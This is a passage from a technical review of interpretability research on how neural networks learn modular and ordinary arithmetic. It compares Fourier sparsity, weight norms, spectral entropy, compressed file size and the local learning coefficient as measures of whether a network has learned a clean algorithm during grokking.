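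They therefore used a stricter test, training a probe (a simple classifier) to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scaled its score so that guessing gives 0% and perfect classification gives 100%. In a transformer they had trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, the probe scored 96% at telling even numbers from odd ones and 85% at identifying the last digit. An LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) trained on the same text had a larger peak at period 10, but the probe did no better than chance on it.

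For example, suppose one coordinate of the embedding is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.2 for even numbers and minus 0.2 for odd ones. Over 1,000 numbers, the energy at period 2 is about 40 times the energy at neighbouring frequencies, because the transform adds up 1,000 small shifts. But someone who guesses from a single number's coordinate whether that number is even will be right only 58% of the time. A model has to add particular numbers, so a pattern that appears only when averaging over the whole vocabulary is of little use to it.

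Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe cannot read remainders from embeddings with no Fourier energy at the matching periods, but that it can still perform near chance however much energy there is. The embeddings they construct in the proof have a peak at period 10 that is barely higher than its neighbours, so the LSTM is the more convincing counterexample.

They also changed the training text to find out where the peaks and the readable remainders come from. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer's peaks remained but the probe did no better than chance. When they moved sequences of numbers into unrelated documents, the score for the last digit fell from 85% to 29%. The frequencies of numbers are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but readable remainders also depend on the words and other numbers around each number.

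A language model may not use a structure in a given calculation, even if that structure is readable. For example, language models represent the months as a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a circle arises in word embeddings if how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends this result to other kinds of symmetry. The circle seems suited to questions such as which month comes six months after August, since that is addition modulo 12, but a model may not use it to answer them.

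Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B instead answers a question about months by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same decimal waves as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from a question about months into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. The sum forms in layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer month before layers 22 to 25. So the model has the twelve-month circle that a modular algorithm would require, but doesn't use it to do the addition.

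A model can add well without a sparse spectrum in its embeddings. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a probe, built from sines and cosines, that reads the exact number from its embedding with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models tested. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. Yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong, against 0.24% for Llama 3 8B. The probe covered only the embeddings, so it would have missed any waves that OLMo's later layers might build.

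### One algorithm or many rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a different account of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They argue that these models don't use a general algorithm but rely on a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each raise the scores of some plausible answers. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even.

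Nikankin and colleagues examined the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that most activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covers, and could classify 91% of the neurons this way. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. They accept that Fourier features play a part, but regard them as only a partial view of the mechanism.

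The spectrum is not enough to distinguish between these accounts. A function that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can contain only waves of periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. For the numbers 0 to 999, that is at most five of 500 frequencies. Even a table with ten random entries, one for each last digit, would therefore have a Gini coefficient of at least 0.99. Some models seem to use such tables. A review of Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature in Claude that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

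The two accounts also overlap, because in Fourier terms a rule about a range of results is mostly a long wave and a rule about even numbers is a short one. Researchers still dispute whether the rules are independent or parts of an organised whole. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer, which supports the second view.

Feucht and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that both accounts can be right. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that write to the part of the hidden state holding the sum. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%.

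The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, their outputs add up to an arrow whose angle gives the sum's remainder for that period. Individually, the neurons look like heuristics. For example, one is most active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. For addition in this model, these narrow rules appear to be parts of a periodic algorithm. We don't yet know whether the same is true of multiplication and division, because Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, in one model, and Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

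### How little of the model this covers

The toy network only adds numbers, and 113 of its 114 tokens are numbers. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, and the spectrum covers only 1,000 of them. The coverage is also partial within arithmetic. GPT-J's hidden states change abruptly at 100, so a helix for two-digit numbers does not simply extend to three-digit numbers. The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B do worst when both numbers are large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection missed some neurons with longer periods. Models that give every digit its own token, such as Google's Gemma 2, need further steps to combine the digits.

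A Fourier transform also needs inputs that have an order. Numbers, months and hours have a natural one, but words like "the" and "Paris" don't. For most of the vocabulary, researchers would have to find another basis before they could measure sparsity.

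## The size of the weights

Researchers can compute the weight norm of any network because it requires no knowledge of the task and, unlike Fourier sparsity, no particular basis. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A network with two weights, 3 and 4, has a squared norm of 25 and a norm of 5. Some studies report the squared norm, and others report the root mean square (RMS) norm, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights, or 3.54 in this example.

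### Why a small norm suggests a clean solution

Weight decay links the norm to cleanness. In the form Nanda and colleagues used, each training step applies the usual gradient update and also shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With their learning rate of 0.001 and decay strength of 1, each step shrinks the weights by 0.1%, so a weight that receives no gradient updates halves in about 690 steps.

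The cross-entropy loss, by contrast, favours larger weights. Even after a network gets every training pair right, larger weights can lower its loss further by widening the gap between the correct logit and the others. Together, the two pressures favour whichever solution produces large logits from a small norm. Varma and colleagues (2023) named this property circuit efficiency. Like Nanda and colleagues, they explained grokking by arguing that the general solution needs a smaller norm to reach the same loss. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi dispute this account in *When Data Falls Short* (2025).

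As an invented example, suppose that, for a given logit gap, memorising adds 0.1 to the squared norm for every training pair, while the general algorithm adds 50 regardless of the number of pairs. With 300 pairs, memorising adds 30, which is less than the general algorithm adds. With the 3,830 pairs used for addition modulo 113, memorising adds 383, which is far more. The two are equal at 500 pairs. On this account, a network with too little data should keep memorising, and a network that has already grokked should lose its general solution if it is retrained on too few pairs. Varma and colleagues called this second effect ungrokking.

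Results for other moduli are consistent with this. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the pairs modulo 401, about 48,000 pairs, and these networks generalised immediately at every decay strength tested. Modulo 53, 30% is only about 840 pairs, and networks trained on that many never generalised with a decay of 1 but did with a decay of 5. In the invented example, the algorithm would save only 34 at 840 pairs, compared with 333 at 3,830, so a stronger decay might be needed to push the network towards it within the training run.

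In their main network, the norm falls smoothly during circuit formation, starting thousands of epochs before the test loss drops, and then sharply during cleanup. Tracking this decline does not require knowing the key frequencies.

### One function, many norms

The main defect of the norm is that networks computing exactly the same function can have very different norms. For example, two consecutive layers might have a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 doesn't change the output, because ReLU(10x) = 10 × ReLU(x) and the second layer cancels the factor of 10. But if each layer started with a squared norm of 1, the total goes from 2 to 100 + 0.01 = 100.01.

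Weight decay partly corrects this. For a general factor c, the total is c² + 1/c², which is smallest at c = 1, so decay tends to bring the layers back into balance. The norm is therefore more informative after long training with weight decay than without it.

The norm also depends on how confident a network is. If all the wrong answers have equal logits, a loss of 0.00000024 on addition modulo 113 requires a gap of about 20 between the right answer's logit and the others. Halving the output weights halves the gap to 10 and raises the loss to about 0.005. The network still uses the same algorithm and gets every answer right, but its norm is smaller.

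### Is there a threshold for grokking?

If the general solution needs only a small norm, grokking might happen whenever the norm falls to a certain level. Manir and Rupa tested this on addition modulo 97 with six networks, training each once. In all six, the RMS norm fell quickly, and test accuracy reached 99% near the bottom of the fall. For the five networks of width 512, the RMS norm at that point averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. Manir and Rupa concluded that the threshold seems to depend on a network's width and not on its architecture, activation function or optimiser.

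The table gives their results, with a rough conversion to the ordinary norm in the last column. The conversion multiplies the RMS norm by the square root of the number of parameters. The parameter counts, estimated from the layer sizes, are 0.18 million for the narrow MLP, 1.15 million for the other MLPs and 3.25 million for the transformers. GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

| Network | Weight decay | Grokking delay (steps) | RMS norm at grokking | Ordinary norm, estimated |
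|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, GELU, width 256 | 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.0695 | 30 |
| MLP, GELU | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 | 25 |
| MLP, GELU | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 | 24 |
| MLP, ReLU | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 | 23 |
| Transformer | 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 | 46 |
| Transformer | 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 | 29 |

The narrow network is the exception when the weights are measured by the RMS norm. Under the ordinary norm it falls among the others, and the transformer with a decay of 1 is the exception. The choice of norm therefore affects both how constant the threshold looks and which network departs from it.

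Even the RMS norms of the two transformers differ by a factor of 1.6, and the transformer with stronger decay has the smaller norm. This could happen without any threshold if stronger decay pulls the norm further down while the algorithm develops. The ReLU result is the best evidence for a threshold, since that network took much longer to grok than the GELU networks but did so at almost the same norm. Manir and Rupa report a 6.9-fold difference in speed, but their GELU run had twice the weight decay. At equal decay, the difference is 3.3-fold.

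### Grokking while the norm rises

All six of those networks had weight decay. Singh and colleagues removed it and still saw grokking, while the norm kept rising. They trained a one-layer transformer, the teacher, on addition or subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a second transformer, the student, on the same operation modulo 107, using both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities, a technique called distillation. Students generalised without weight decay even from only 20% of the pairs. Networks without a teacher could not generalise from that few pairs, with or without weight decay.

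Singh and colleagues say this shows that the norm doesn't have to fall. That is true for distilled students, but they were trained on the outputs of a network that had already learned the general solution. Without a teacher, networks trained on 30% of the pairs with no weight decay did not grok within 15,000 steps, which agrees with Nanda's results.

The loss function may also explain part of the rise. Singh and colleagues replaced the usual softmax, which exponentiates logits, with StableMax, which uses x + 1 instead of e^x for a positive logit x. Suppose the correct logit is 10 and the 106 others are 0. The cross-entropy is 0.005 with softmax but 2.36 with StableMax, so a network trained with StableMax needs much larger logits to get a low loss. Larger logits usually mean larger weights.

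A narrower form of circuit efficiency is consistent with these results. It compares two solutions at the same loss, so a network's total norm can rise during training even if the general solution has the smaller norm of the two. Without weight decay, however, the smaller norm cannot move the network towards that solution.

Other penalties can take the place of weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained an MLP on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. The network grokked both when they penalised the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm) and when they penalised the sum of a matrix's singular values (the nuclear norm). Under the ℓ1 penalty, the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm of the weights rose while the network generalised.

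Their theory divides training into two stages. If the penalty is weak enough, the network first fits the training data while staying close to its starting weights. The penalty then slowly moves it towards the solution with the lowest penalty among those that fit the data. This second stage takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). It leads to generalisation only if the solution that generalises has the lowest penalty.

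Manir and Rupa's weight decay experiments provide a check on this formula. At a fixed learning rate, their MLPs had average delays of 220,000, 45,333 and 25,333 steps for weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. Multiplying each delay by its weight decay gives 22, 23 and 25, which are nearly equal, so the formula fits the MLPs well. It does not fit their transformers, where raising the weight decay from 0.5 to 2 lengthened the average delay from 35,333 to 65,333 steps. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, which is close to how they trained the MLPs, but they trained the transformers with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight.

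The ℓ1 result differs from that of Nanda and colleagues, who tried ℓ1 penalties of strength 1, 10 and 100 on their transformer and never saw grokking. The two studies used different architectures, so their results do not directly conflict. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the Fourier algorithm needs it spread out. Given the theory of Notsawo and colleagues, the penalties may instead have been too strong.

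Nanda and colleagues saw grokking with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. With half the neurons switched off at a time, networks exceeded 99.95% test accuracy, but the Gini coefficient of their embeddings was only 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for one-layer networks trained with weight decay on the same task. The choice of regulariser can therefore greatly affect how clean the weights look, even when the networks are about equally accurate.

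### Equal norms, different accuracy

A more direct test is to compare networks with the same norm. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained ten one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1. Among the saved checkpoints, they found pairs with nearly the same norm but very different test accuracy, so the norm alone can't show whether a network has generalised.

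In these runs the norm rose and then levelled off, whereas in Manir and Rupa's transformers it fell, even with the same optimiser and weight decay. The starting weights may explain the difference, since weight decay shrinks large weights, but small weights have to grow before the network can fit the data.

Truong and colleagues propose spectral entropy as a better predictor of when grokking will happen. It measures how evenly the variance of the last hidden layer's activations is spread over directions, and multiplying all the activations by a constant does not change it. They fitted the time remaining until grokking as a power of each candidate predictor, using 1,436 measurements from before grokking.

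| Predictor | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Distance of the entropy from its value at grokking | 0.507 |
| Entropy | 0.379 |
| Weight norm | 0.074 |

The first row has an unfair advantage because it uses the average entropy at grokking, about 0.61, which is known only after the runs finish. Truong and colleagues did not give the norm a similar reference value. The fairer comparison is 0.379 against 0.074, which still clearly favours entropy.

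They also mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's during training, which keeps the entropy from falling as it normally would. This delayed grokking from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average. In a second experiment, they kept the mixing and also rescaled the weights throughout training so that the norm followed its usual path. Grokking happened in 28 of 30 runs, and in those it came even later, at step 22,664 on average. The usual norm was therefore not enough for grokking to happen on time. But the rescaling may itself have slowed training, and they had no run with rescaling alone to check this.

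Low entropy is not sufficient for generalization either. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level at which the transformers grokked, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

### After the network has generalised

A measure of cleanness should also change if a network loses its general solution. Prakash and Martin (2026) studied this loss in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* by training networks for up to ten million steps, far longer than usual. Their main example is a three-layer MLP trained without weight decay to recognise handwritten digits, using 1,000 images from MNIST. Test accuracy peaked after about one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The norm rose both while test accuracy improved and while it fell. With a weight decay of 0.01, the norm did not keep growing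 and test accuracy fell only slightly.

Prakash and Martin compared the norm with two measures that Golechha proposed in 2024. Activation sparsity is the share of neuron activations below a chosen threshold, averaged over neurons and training examples. Absolute weight entropy is −Σ |w| ln |w|, summed over the weights. Neither measure clearly marked the collapse. Activation sparsity rose for most of training, apart from a slight dip near peak accuracy, and was similar at the peak and after the collapse.

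Both measures also have the norm's rescaling problem. Suppose two layers each have 100 weights equal to 0.1, which gives each layer a squared norm of 1, as in the earlier example. Each layer has an absolute weight entropy of 23, for a total of 46. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the other by 10 changes their entropies to 0 and 4.6, for a total of 4.6, although the network still computes the same function. Activation sparsity changes too, because the rescaling moves some small activations above the threshold.

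A few extremely large weights appeared with the collapse. In the first layer, for example, one weight reached −14.78 while most stayed near zero. The norm can't isolate this change, because one weight of 10 contributes as much to it as 100 weights of 1. Prakash and Martin detected the change by randomly shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and checking whether the matrix was still unusually strong in some direction. They found no such directions before the collapse and an average of 7.5 in the first layer afterwards. But with weight decay they found two even though accuracy barely fell, so the number of directions does not reliably show how much accuracy a network has lost.

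The MNIST setup is also artificial. Prakash and Martin multiplied the starting weights by 8 and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier MNIST experiment with the same two changes and found that the delayed generalisation disappeared with ordinary starting weights and all the data. They attribute the delay to a poorly calibrated final layer combined with internal representations that get worse early in training. Such MNIST results are therefore weak evidence about how the norm relates to a clean solution.

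Prakash and Martin's modular addition network is more relevant here. Its test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. Their abstract reports a fall to chance, but chance on this task is below 1%. They compared the norm with the two rival measures only on MNIST, so it is unknown how the rival measures would behave during the collapse on modular addition.

### Norms in pretrained networks

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has no normalisation layers, but pretrained language models usually have them. A common type divides a list of activations by its root mean square. The lists (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13), so the overall scale of the activations doesn't affect the output.

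Some weights can change size without changing the function the network computes. In a common design, each block normalises its input, and a final normalisation comes before the output weights. Multiplying the embeddings and everything the blocks add to the running state by 10 then leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged. The tiny difference comes from a constant that guards against division by zero. Attention computes its scores by multiplying queries by keys, so multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 also leaves the scores unchanged.

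When a normalisation layer cancels the size of a set of weights, shrinking those weights through weight decay affects how fast the network learns but does not make the function simpler. The learning speed changes because an update of a given size turns a small weight vector further than a large one.

In a rough model, the norm then depends only on the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. Suppose an optimiser with learning rate η changes every weight by about η at each step, at right angles to the current weights. Each step adds η² to the average squared weight, and weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλ times that average. The two balance when the average squared weight is η/(2λ). With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the RMS norm settles at about 0.039. Doubling the learning rate raises the norm by 41%, whatever the network has learned.

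The circuit efficiency argument also applies poorly to language models. It depends on a network having two ways to fit the same training data almost perfectly, so that their norms determine which one it learns. Language models are trained on most of their text only a few times and never get close to zero loss on it, so the norm does not determine what they learn in the same way.

Different models are also hard to compare because the norm grows with the number of parameters. At the same RMS norm of 0.02, a model with 8 billion parameters has a norm of about 1,790 and one with 70 billion has a norm of about 5,290. Dividing by the square root of the number of parameters removes this effect, but not the differences due to normalisation, learning rate and decay. Comparing checkpoints from one training run avoids some of these problems, although the learning rate usually changes during the run.

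To examine the pretrained models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Prakash and Martin used an exponent instead of norms. The exponent describes how quickly the number of strong directions in a weight matrix falls as strength increases, and it doesn't change when a whole layer is multiplied by a constant. Many layers had exponents below 2, which they interpret as overfitting based on their theory, but they did not show that these layers make the models perform worse. Truong and colleagues leave testing spectral entropy on language models to future work.

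## How far the weights can be compressed

Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down under a stated code, is largely unaffected by the scale of the weights. Multiplying every weight by 10 changes a network's norm but makes the list of weights no harder to write down. Description length is also intuitively linked to cleanness, because if a network has learned a simple algorithm, most of the detail in its weights should be superfluous and a small file should be enough to reproduce its behaviour.

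### Bits for the model and bits for the data

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain two-part description length with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the correct outputs in as few bits as possible. She first sends a model, then whatever Bob still needs in order to get from the model's predictions to the correct outputs. The total length is

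L = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h)

Here α(h) is the probability their agreed code assigns to the model h in advance, and p(Y | X, h) is the probability the model assigns to the correct outputs Y for the inputs X. The second part is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the examples and converted from nats to bits.

In addition modulo 113, one answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits without a model, so the answers to 20% of the pairs take about 17,400 bits, or 2.2 kilobytes. A lookup table of those answers reduces the second part to zero, but the table itself takes 17,400 bits, so Alice saves nothing. A one-line program that computes (a + b) mod 113 also reduces the second part to zero and takes a few hundred bits at most.

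The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute it. Someone looking for the shortest program would have to run every shorter candidate to see what it produces, but some candidates never stop, and no procedure can always tell which ones (the halting problem). Any compressor gives an upper bound, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that produces the original. A better compressor can lower the bound, but it can't show that no better one exists.

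### Discarding detail before compressing

A trained network's weights contain a lot of random detail, left over from their starting values and from the randomness of training, and random detail does not compress. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues therefore remove detail that has little effect on the loss before they compress the weights, much as JPEG removes detail that the eye does not notice.

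1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Keep the strongest patterns until their share of the total strength reaches a threshold τ.
2. Round all the remaining numbers to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ.
3. Run the network with these coarser weights. Reject them if the loss has changed by a tolerance ε or more.
4. Otherwise, compress the weights with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the file size.
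5. Use the results so far to choose new values of τ and Δ, repeat, and return the smallest file.

Dropping patterns saves space only if few are left. A matrix with 128 rows and 512 columns has 65,536 entries, and each pattern takes 128 + 512 = 640 numbers. Ten patterns take 6,400 numbers, but 103 take more than the original matrix, so the algorithm then keeps the matrix whole. Rounding also saves space, since a weight between 0 and 1 rounded to the nearest 0.01 takes about 6.7 bits instead of the usual 32.

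Spectral entropy measures how many patterns a matrix effectively has. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares s₁, s₂ and so on. Then

H = −Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ, and effective rank = e^H

| Singular values | Shares | Spectral entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 3.30 |
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.71 | 2.03 |
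| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Effective rank here describes weights, although Truong and colleagues use the same name for a measure of activations. Multiplying a matrix by a constant does not change its effective rank.

The file size is slightly less robust, because DeMoss and colleagues use a single step size for the whole network. Suppose two layers with equally many weights each need 100 levels per weight, or 6.6 bits. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 can leave the network's function unchanged, but the second layer then needs a step ten times finer. The first layer has to use the same step, and its weights are ten times larger, so it has 10,000 levels, or 13.3 bits per weight, and the total grows by half.

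### The rise and fall of complexity

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, multiplication, subtraction and division modulo 113. On all four tasks, the compressed size of the network rose as it memorised its training pairs and fell as it generalised. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed large.

These results depend on the quality of the compression. The full method produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than bzip2 alone did, and the size of the bzip2 files hardly changed during training. Rounding without dropping patterns produced files about twice as large as the full method's. The rise and fall was still visible in some networks, but not in the addition and subtraction networks regularised only by weight decay. On a new task, a flat curve could therefore mean either that the network's complexity has not changed or that the compressor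 is too weak to detect the change.

The regularisation also complicates the main result. Besides weight decay, DeMoss and colleagues penalised spectral entropy during training and added random noise to the weights, which stops a network from relying on their last digits. Training therefore discouraged the network from using the same detail that the compressor removes. This probably made the fall in file size steeper, but it can't fully explain it, because the same regularisation applied during memorisation, when the files were large.

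Unlike Fourier sparsity, this measure doesn't require knowing the right basis. Relabelling the numbers only reorders the columns of the embedding, which doesn't affect its singular values. Nguyen had to relabel numbers by their discrete logarithms before the multiplication network looked sparse, but its embedding has the same effective rank with or without the relabelling.

The compressed networks are still very large for what they do. DeMoss and colleagues also computed a bound on the error on new data, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

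error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the description length, here in nats, and n is the number of training examples. With 2,554 examples (20% of the pairs), the square root is below 1 only if the file is smaller than about 900 bytes. The one-layer network has roughly 226,000 weights, which take up about 900 kilobytes uncompressed. If compression makes the file 40 times smaller, it is still about 23 kilobytes and the square root is about 5, which makes the bound meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 1. None of the networks in the study reached a meaningful bound. DeMoss and colleagues attribute this to large networks and little data.

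In the two-part code, Alice would send less data by sending the 2.2 kilobytes of training answers instead of the 23-kilobyte network. Even the answers to all 12,769 pairs take only about 11 kilobytes. The network's algorithm fits in a line of code, but this compressor leaves the weights much longer than that.

Complexity can also be measured without compressing weights. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) estimate how many different linear functions a network uses across its inputs by moving in a straight line from one input to another and checking how straight the output's path is. On three small tasks, including addition modulo 31, this number fell as the network went from memorising to generalising. The number was informative only when measured from the first hidden layer. On a task that compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit, it rose again after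 the network had generalised, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was switching between handling three cases per digit and four. Both methods give correct answers, so a network can become more complex without becoming less accurate.

### The local learning coefficient

Rounding works because small changes to the weights often barely affect the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much room there is for such changes. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameter values can give the same function. Take all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the trained loss, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

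V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so the weights don't need to be very precise. Picking out a region of volume V takes about log₂(1/V) bits, which is λ log₂(1/ε) plus a constant. The table gives three examples for a network with two weights, leaving out the constant.

| Loss above its minimum | Acceptable weights | LLC | Bits at ε = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
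| w₁² + w₂² | A small disc | 1 | 10 |
| w₁², with w₂ irrelevant | A strip | 1/2 | 5 |
| w₁⁴, with w₂ irrelevant | A wider strip | 1/4 | 2.5 |

In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, the LLC is d/2. Neural networks have many redundant weights, so their LLC can be much lower than d/2. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the LLC stays the same under very general changes of coordinates, so it avoids the problem that rescaling layers causes for the norm and the file size.

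Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the LLC to two-part codes. They proved that a two-part code exists that is about λ ln n longer, for n examples, than a code based on the true distribution of the data. This code gives shorter descriptions to functions that take up more of the space of possible weights. A less formal argument suggests that the number of bits per weight needed to stay within a given tolerance rises in proportion to the LLC. DeMoss and colleagues obtained results of a similar form, fitting file size as a linear function of the logarithm of the tolerance.

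Researchers estimate the LLC of a large network because they can't calculate it exactly. They move the weights randomly around their trained values and measure how much the loss rises on average.

The estimates work fairly well on modular addition. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, found that the LLC of networks that generalise grows linearly with the modulus. For networks that memorise a random operation, it grows roughly quadratically, as does the number of pairs to memorise. The LLC can therefore be used to distinguish an algorithm from a lookup table without referring to Fourier frequencies. It is much less sensitive to how many frequencies the algorithm uses. At the largest modulus tested, networks that had learned between four and seven frequencies had LLCs within about 10% of each other.

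Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC through training in two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC peaked and then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed, even though the estimate used only training data. However, its final value increased in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, and networks of every width generalised. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks, which had a different architecture, the LLC rose more slowly than network size. The LLC is therefore safer for comparing checkpoints of one network than for comparing different networks.

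A low LLC doesn't guarantee a clean solution either. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) compared two models of a sine-wave problem: a wide network, which memorised, and a linear model built from Fourier waves, which generalised. The memorising network had the lower LLC because it had so many redundant weights. Lakkapragada mentions this only in a footnote and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence.

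### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between the LLC and compression on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. For each checkpoint, they compressed the model until its loss rose by 0.5 nats, then compared the amount of compression with the estimated LLC.

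| Method | What they measured | Relation to a higher LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding (quantisation), with the range chosen to minimise loss | Fewest levels per weight | More levels needed, nearly in a straight line |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Fewest levels per weight | More levels needed, less close to a line |
| Dropping weak patterns from weight matrices (factorisation) | Smallest share of parameters | Mostly a larger share needed |
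| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Most noise tolerated | Mostly less noise tolerated |
| Adding equal noise to all weights | Most noise tolerated | No simple pattern |

For the first method, straight lines fitted the data with R² of at least 0.98, but Urdshals and colleagues fitted only the checkpoints within the linear range. The relation was looser for factorisation, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the share of parameters needed stopped rising late in training. The researchers also tried removing attention heads, but the results were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

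The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because in most of the models both the LLC and the number of levels needed rise smoothly throughout training. Any other quantity that grew steadily during training might correlate with the number of levels about as well. Comparing different models at the same training step would be a stronger test, but Urdshals and colleagues compare checkpoints only within a single model because LLC estimates depend on settings that vary between models.

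The absolute values are not credible either. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of parameters. An LLC of 500 would imply that about 5,000 bits (625 bytes) could specify the model to within 1/1,024 of a nat, ignoring the constant. Urdshals and colleagues list this as an open problem with the method, and treat the agreement with compression as a check that the estimates still contain useful information.

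### Does compressible mean clean?

The Pythia models became harder to compress as they trained, whereas the arithmetic networks became easier to compress when they generalised. File size is informative only alongside the loss. Judged by file size alone, Pythia's earliest checkpoints would be its cleanest, and a network that has learned nothing would seem cleaner still, because setting all its weights to zero hardly changes its loss. The two-part code therefore counts both file size and loss.

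Language models also store many facts, which take up space even when the mechanism that retrieves them is orderly. A telephone directory with a million arbitrary seven-digit numbers needs at least 2.9 megabytes for the numbers alone, although the method for looking one up is simple. Urdshals and colleagues note that a large fraction of a language model's capacity goes to memorisation, much of which may be irrelevant to any particular ability. A large file can therefore contain clean mechanisms along with a lot of data.

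Conversely, compression can destroy a clean mechanism while barely changing the average loss. Suppose the answers to addition problems make up one token in 10,000, and compression reduces a model that always got them right to guessing among 1,000 numbers. The loss on those tokens rises by 6.9 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.0007, far below the tolerance of 0.5 used for Pythia. To find out how compactly a model stores addition, a researcher would have to measure the loss on addition problems alone.

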